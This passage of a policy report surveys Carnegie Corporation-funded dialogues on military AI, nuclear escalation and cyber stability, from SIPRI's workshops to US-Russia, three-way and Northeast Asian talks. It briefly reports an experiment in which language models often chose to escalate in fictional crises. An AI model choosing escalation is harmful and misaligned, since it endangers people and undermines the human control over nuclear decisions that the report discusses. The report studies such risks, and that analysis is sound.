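Other measures need cooperation. The final report suggests that governments publish their policies on military AI and name an official whom other countries can contact about it. Nuclear-armed states could also do joint research on AI safety, especially on how to test machine-learning systems, because no reliable method existed and they would all benefit from one. A more ambitious idea is a shared way for underwater vehicles to identify themselves as friend or foe.

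The last group of proposals would limit AI in nuclear forces. States could ban fully automated nuclear command systems, keep autonomous surveillance vehicles out of certain areas, or promise not to use AI-enabled cyberattacks against one another's nuclear command. Verification is the main difficulty, because inspectors would have to read the code of a nuclear command system, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a ban might have to operate without inspections, as the 1972 treaty against biological weapons does.

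Workshop participants generally thought a treaty was premature. Some, notably Russians and Americans, also rejected SIPRI's view that every nuclear-armed state should adopt a no-first-use policy. SIPRI suggested starting with Track II meetings to raise awareness, turning the results into policy ideas at Track 1.5 and leaving the negotiating to governments.

### From the AI of 2020 to the AI of 2025

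The final report describes the AI of 2020, which could recognise patterns but worked reliably only on the task it was built for. It calls general-purpose AI science fiction for the foreseeable future and predicts that the latest advances will take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities. Both judgements are out of date, though the report's warnings about opaque systems and operators who trust them too much have held up better.

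In June 2025, SIPRI published the research paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, also with a grant from the Corporation. The paper was not based on workshops. By then Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine listed aerospace attacks, including those by drones, as possible grounds for a nuclear response.

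Chernavskikh and Palayer concentrate on AI outside nuclear forces. They are mainly concerned with software that helps commanders make decisions by organising information, predicting events or recommending actions. A person may still give every order, but base those orders on summaries and advice that nobody has time to check. Language models make this worse because a system that converses fluently can seem more capable than it is. They cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which language models often chose to escalate in fictional crises. They also argue that AI handles puzzles well, such as where a missile will land, but not mysteries, such as what an enemy leader intends.

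Their other concern, which Li also raised in Beijing, is that autonomous conventional weapons could threaten a state's ability to retaliate. SIPRI now distinguishes more sharply between countries. Large and varied arsenals will probably survive, while the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. The remedies are modest: training operators to challenge a machine's advice, requiring several people to approve nuclear use, and setting up military hotlines.

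SIPRI has also examined what "human control" means. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, call for guidelines on how far AI may be used in nuclear systems that go beyond keeping a "human in the loop". A president who has two minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation would meet that standard but may not be in control. In October 2025, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* found that states generally agree on human control over nuclear decisions but not on how to define it or put it into practice.

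### Did governments take up the ideas?

SIPRI's project clearly reached the second step of the four-step test, with meetings and publications. SIPRI also presented the results to outsiders, for example at a launch event in Seoul with the Swedish embassy, though a launch is weaker evidence than a briefing for officials who decide nuclear policy.

Several official texts match SIPRI's proposal that states commit to human control over nuclear launches. France, Britain and the United States made this commitment in July 2022, and China joined the United States in a similar statement in November 2024. SIPRI cites these commitments in its June 2025 paper but does not claim credit for them. The principle was not new either, since workshop participants already thought that nuclear-armed states generally accepted it. The proposal for agreed limits on AI in nuclear forces has had less success. Su and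 colleagues found in 2025 that no dedicated framework for governing nuclear AI existed.

China has become somewhat more open about its positions. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 was the first with a chapter on governing outer space, cyberspace and AI, according to *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026). SIPRI had asked governments to publish such policies, but China may well have done so for its own reasons.

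The influence of another project the Corporation funded is easier to trace, though that project was not a dialogue. In early 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by two American researchers, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, on AI risks and confidence-building measures. These measures are voluntary steps that make states less likely to misread one another. Horowitz had also written a chapter for SIPRI's first volume.

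Horowitz was less hopeful than SIPRI about formal arms control. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), he remarked that nobody had arms control for electricity. He preferred openness, common standards and rules of conduct for autonomous vehicles, modelled on agreements that keep rival navies from colliding. Like SIPRI, he thought a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons would be worth having even if nobody could verify it.

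In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had appointed, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also proposed discussing AI with both countries. Horowitz told the CNAS audience that he was "very pleased to see the integration of some of the recommendations" from the report he and Scharre had written.

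That is evidence that an official advisory body took up the ideas, but it comes from someone who had proposed them. Horowitz and Scharre had also both consulted for the commission, so it could have heard the ideas directly from them rather than from the report the Corporation paid for. Horowitz said the commission had relied on its own research, and Scharre declined to take credit. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022 to work on policy for emerging military technology, which gave him a chance to apply his ideas. But he had been writing about AI and nuclear stability since at least 2019, so his appointment does not show that the 2021 report changed policy.

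## Dialogues with Russia and among several powers

Besides SIPRI's workshops, the Corporation has funded smaller meetings between only Russians and Americans, mainly on nuclear arms control and the risk of confrontation. A newer project, the Roundtable on Military Cyber Stability, also includes China and Europe. Its stated subject is cyber operations.

### Talks between Americans and Russians

In September 2018, the Corporation's board approved a six-month grant to the Endowment for "strengthening the guardrails in U.S.-Russian relations". American and Russian experts and former officials would look for limited steps that could lower the risk of confrontation and make recommendations to both governments. A year later, the board approved a ten-month second phase. The Corporation lists both grants without amounts, participants or resulting reports. The description of the second grant mentions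 nuclear stability, but neither description mentions AI or cyber operations.

An earlier Endowment project, funded in March 2017, aimed to reach the Russian government more directly. It included informal conversations with Russian officials as well as experts, to supplement talks between the two governments.

The Corporation also funded a Russian convenor, the non-profit Center for Policy Studies in Russia, better known as PIR Center. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Center for Policy Studies in Russia*, a two-year grant in December 2016 paid for a Track 1.5 working group on the erosion of strategic stability and the consequences of nuclear modernisation. The group would publish its recommendations. A second two-year grant, in December 2018, funded a working group of "high-level Russian and American experts" on strategic stability and arms control. Under both grants, the centre would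 also involve young specialists who could maintain the contacts later. These descriptions don't mention AI or cyber operations either.

The records describe plans, not outcomes, so they do not show that either convenor influenced a government. All of these grants were due to end by the close of 2020, more than a year before Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion made similar projects much harder to start.

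### After the invasion and the end of New START

Official talks had only recently resumed when the war began. Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva in June 2021, and their governments then opened consultations on strategic stability. They agreed to form two working groups, one on the principles of future arms control and the other on capabilities (Romashkina 2022, *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability*).

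The invasion ended the consultations. At a public discussion in February 2026, Feodor Voitolovsky, who directs a Moscow institute for international relations, recalled that the Biden administration had offered to continue talks on strategic stability during the war, but that Russia was not ready. The Stimson Center published the discussion as *The Expiration of New Start*.

Unofficial contacts were also disrupted. Stepanova's *U.S.-Russia Military to Military Dialogue* summarised four online discussions that retired American and Russian officers held in 2020 and 2021, on subjects including emerging technology and cybersecurity. By the time the report came out, most of the activities to reduce tension that it mentioned had "been suspended since hostilities began".

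The Corporation's grants to the Endowment changed in a similar way. On March 10, 2022, two weeks after the invasion, the board approved another two years of core support for the Endowment's Moscow centre. By the next renewal, in March 2024, the money was going to a centre in Berlin. The 2020 description of the Moscow centre mentioned "convening meetings, round tables, and conferences", while the descriptions of the Berlin centre emphasise research and an online publication that reaches readers inside Russia.

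The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin had suspended Russia's participation during the war but promised to stay within the limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump responded favourably in public, but two days before the treaty expired the United States had still not officially answered.

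The end of the treaty gives unofficial experts more to discuss, because there are no agreed limits and a successor would have to deal with new weapons and probably with China. But a Track II proposal is most useful when diplomats can take it into a negotiation, and none was under way. Matthew Bunn of Harvard, another speaker at the Stimson event, did not expect a long treaty soon but hoped for reciprocal, informal steps, which outside experts could help design before formal talks begin.

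Voitolovsky's answers at the event also showed how little a non-official can promise. He said Moscow was now willing to discuss strategic stability even before the war ended. But when the moderator asked how long Putin's offer would stand, Voitolovsky replied that this was a question for Putin and that he himself was "just an irresponsible academic".

### The National Academy of Sciences

Two months before New START expired, the Corporation approved its 24-month, $350,000 grant for US–Russia Track II talks at the National Academy of Sciences. According to Carnegie Corporation (2026), the grant is meant to develop recommendations for reducing risks and to sustain "relationships essential for crisis management". The second aim does not depend on an official negotiation. In a crisis, people in each capital would already know someone on the other side whom they could ask what was happening.

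The grant announcements do not name the participants or the Russian partner. The fullest public account of the Academy's approach comes from Rita Guenther, a senior program officer who has led its meetings with Russian experts for years. At the Stimson event she said Track II lets participants learn what the other side sees as its main threats, explain their own government's thinking without having to endorse it, and work through possible solutions in detail. She favoured accepting Putin's offer because it would give experts more time.

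Guenther also distinguished public events from the "quiet discussions" that some subjects require. This may be why the Academy's own talks are hard for outsiders to follow. She was cautious about results, saying it was unclear what policy would allow at any given moment, and she did not claim that the talks had changed a government decision.

AI does not appear in either description of the grant, but it would be hard to avoid in a discussion of strategic stability. Bunn listed it among the technologies that complicate the nuclear balance, along with missile defence, precise conventional weapons, cyber operations and space weapons. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at Voitolovsky's institute, said that Russia worries less about any one technology than about AI tying many of them together. He described a hypersonic vehicle releasing small drones that find a mobile missile launcher on their own.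 Like Li Xiang in SIPRI's East Asian volume, he worried that such combinations would make an American first strike look feasible.

Guenther replied that experts could take such problems one at a time and make progress where there were openings. Her remarks suggest that the Academy's dialogue could address AI, though the Stimson event was not one of its sessions.

### A promise of three-way talks

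Official talks may now return in a different form. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and declared that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration gave no time frame and no commitment to reduce arsenals, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 for each of the other two. In February, Voitolovsky had been "very skeptical" about a three-way treaty, partly because it would raise the question of including Britain and France. Bunn thought Washington would not accept limits on its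 own forces while China's grew freely.

A promise to hold talks is much easier to make than a treaty. If the talks take place, experts who already meet in three-way dialogues could contribute. The Corporation funds one such dialogue, on cyber operations.

### The Roundtable on Military Cyber Stability

The SecDev Foundation in Ottawa hosts the Roundtable, which brings together the United States, China, Russia and "NATO/EU". The Corporation's $400,000 grant runs for 24 months from September 2025. Carnegie Corporation's grant record, *SecDev Foundation*, describes the Roundtable as "active", so it evidently existed before the grant.

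The foundation plans a continuing dialogue and an annual conference. Participants are supposed to develop common ways of analysing cyber conflict, write adaptable protocols for managing a crisis, brief policymakers in their own countries and publish a joint assessment of emerging threats. If the project does all of this, it will reach the third step of the four-step test, leaving only the fourth, which requires an official to credit it for a decision. So far there appears to be no public list of participants, no dated meeting and no publication.

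The description does not cover what a crisis protocol would contain. One possible model is the tacit understanding that spy agencies have about expelling diplomats, which Sean Kanuck, a former US national intelligence officer for cyber issues, described in Bloomberg Opinion's *Managing Cyberwar With Vodka* (2019). If the United States expels four Russian spies, it judges Moscow's response by how many Americans have to leave. No comparable understanding exists for cyberattacks, so a government can't easily tell whether the other side means only to retaliate or to escalate. A protocol could establish what counts as a proportionate response and whom to contact before making one.

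### From a hacked network to a nuclear crisis

The Corporation's description lists nuclear command networks and crisis communications among the systems that new cyber capabilities affect. Governments have worried about this for decades. Schneider (2026), the Hoover Institution scholar who wrote scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, writes that the film *WarGames* led President Reagan to order the Pentagon's first study of its cyber vulnerabilities. She considers the problem unsolved, and cyberattacks have since become a normal part of military competition.

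Schneider distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, as SIPRI's report did. The Endowment's project with Shanghai experts was mainly concerned with inadvertent escalation. In 2016, before funding that project, Carnegie Corporation published an exchange in which the security scholar Austin Long argued that a state that finds a rival in one of its networks may wrongly conclude that the rival is also in its nuclear command system. James Acton, a nuclear expert at the Endowment, thought the danger depended heavily on the context, because hacking a regional adversary that has no nuclear weapons is very different from hacking Russia or China in a major war.

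How far an intrusion spreads also depends on the network's design. Schneider compares designs using percolation theory, the mathematics of whether networks stay connected as their parts fail. A network that runs through a few central hubs can be fast and easy to control, but an attacker who disables the hubs may cut off everything else. Adding routes makes the network harder to break, though it can also give an intruder more ways in. As a result, no design is best for control, speed and resilience at once.

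AI adds another weak point. TNSR's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast about Schneider's essay, notes her warning that data manipulation becomes a greater risk as surveillance networks depend more on AI. An attacker might mislead commanders by altering an AI system's input data, without touching the launch equipment.

Governments would rely on crisis communications to clear up such a mistake. If the same attack disabled a hotline or made officials doubt that a message was genuine, they would have to guess the other side's intentions. The Roundtable's participants therefore have a reason to agree in advance on backup channels and ways to authenticate messages, although the grant description doesn't commit them to either.

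The description mentions "emerging technologies" but not AI. Cyber operations are certainly on the agenda and AI is likely to come up, but no source confirms that it has.

### The Roundtable's possible predecessors

An earlier series of meetings may suggest who attends. Kanuck and John Mallery, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped to organise unofficial cyber talks among Americans, Russians and Chinese from late 2016. The group met at MIT, in China, in France and in Washington before the Russian foreign ministry hosted it in Moscow in December 2018. An older version of the talks, begun through NATO in the mid-2000s, had not included China.

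These were Track 1.5 meetings with some senior participants. Those in Moscow included John Costello, who worked on cybersecurity policy at the US Department of Homeland Security; Andrey Krutskikh, a Kremlin adviser; and Chen Zhimin, a former senior official in China's cyberspace agency. Participants practised responding to a hypothetical cyberattack. Nigel Inkster, a former British intelligence officer, said the meetings let them "see how people react to certain things, certain proposals", and that people sometimes said more after dinner and a few drinks.

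Rafal Rohozinski, whom the Bloomberg column quotes on what the Western side had learned, connects the earlier meetings to the Roundtable. Digital Watch's *Cyber Stability 2018* identifies him as chief executive of The SecDev Group, which shares the foundation's name. The subject and the main countries also match, so it is plausible that the Roundtable grew out of the earlier meetings, but neither the column nor the Corporation's description mentions the other project. There were also other such talks. RSA Conference's speaker profile *John Mallery* dates his Track 1.5 work with Chinese and Russian experts to 2010.

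Whether or not the projects are connected, the earlier talks exposed a disagreement that could complicate the Roundtable's joint threat assessment. Kanuck said Americans want to protect "the pipes", the equipment that keeps the internet running, while Russia and China care much more about the content that passes through them. Rohozinski gave the example of Westerners asking Russia to arrest someone who runs a malicious server in St Petersburg, and Russians asking why the West won't take down a Chechen website that breaks Russian law. A joint list of threats would have to include both kinds of complaint or leave out what one side considers most important.

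Eli Lake, who wrote the column, thought the meetings could make cyber conflict more predictable, but he saw a danger in the first option and warned American officials not to endorse Russian and Chinese censorship in return for stability. Limiting the talks to attacks on nuclear command and hotlines would avoid much of the dispute, because those attacks threaten all the participants and have little to do with censorship.

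### Regional talks in Northeast Asia

Carnegie Corporation approved a total of $2.5 million in grants for the Academy's talks, the Roundtable and four other projects between September 2025 and March 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions AI.

| Organiser | Participants | Grant | Technology in the description, apart from nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences | United States, Russia | $350,000, 24 months | None |
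| SecDev Foundation | United States, China, Russia, NATO/EU | $400,000, 24 months | Cyber operations |
| University of California, San Diego | United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea, sometimes North Korea | $400,000, 24 months | None |
| National Committee on American Foreign Policy | United States and Northeast Asia | $600,000, 36 months | None |
| Inter Mediate | Four pairs of nuclear rivals | $400,000, 24 months | None |
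| Council on Strategic Risks | Not named | $350,000, 12 months | Space |

The oldest of these is the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which an institute at the University of California, San Diego, has organised since 1993. It meets every year and now draws about 60 academics, policy experts, diplomats and military officers, according to Carnegie Corporation's *University of California, San Diego*. North Koreans attend when they choose to. The agenda includes North Korea's nuclear weapons, Taiwan and disputes at sea.

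Just before or after the main meeting, military and defence officials also hold a workshop where they tell one another about their forces, doctrines and exercises, which is itself a confidence-building measure. Officers could use the workshop to explain how their forces use AI, but nothing in the grant descriptions indicates that they do.

Serving officials attend the dialogue, so it does not need to arrange briefings to reach governments. The Corporation has called it one of the longest-running and most authoritative forums of its kind, but has not credited it with any particular decision. The September 2025 grant is the Corporation's last for the dialogue, and the grant description includes no reason for ending support. The organisers will need to replace the money after about September 2027.

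The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP) discusses some of the same subjects in its Forum on Asia Pacific Security. NCAFP lists the forum's subjects as regional stability, deterrence, economic security and crisis management, and plans to bring in younger participants. Its grant averages $200,000 a year, the same as San Diego's, which is enough for one or two sessions a year at the usual price of such meetings.

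### Crisis channels and nuclear weapons in space

Inter Mediate's project covers four pairs of countries: the United States and China, India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and North Korea. The charity aims to strengthen crisis channels, reduce misperceptions and prepare for later nuclear diplomacy. The project addresses only nuclear risk.

If divided equally among the four pairs, the $400,000 grant would give each $100,000 over two years, about the price of one inexpensive Track II session. That is too little to pay for four regular series of formal meetings. Inter Mediate may have other funders, or may rely on private contacts, which cost less. Private contacts would also leave little public record, and the Corporation's announcements name no intermediaries or meetings.

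The Council on Strategic Risks is holding international dialogues on a narrower problem, how to strengthen the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and will also recommend policies. The work involves space technology, but the descriptions do not mention AI or list the participating countries. The 12-month grant, approved in December 2025, is due to end this month.

A ban is easier to defend if other countries can detect a violation. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, its board gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $400,000 at the same meeting to study whether new technology could confirm or rule out a nuclear warhead on a satellite. This is a research project, not a dialogue, and it runs for 24 months, so the council's talks will probably finish before it produces an answer.
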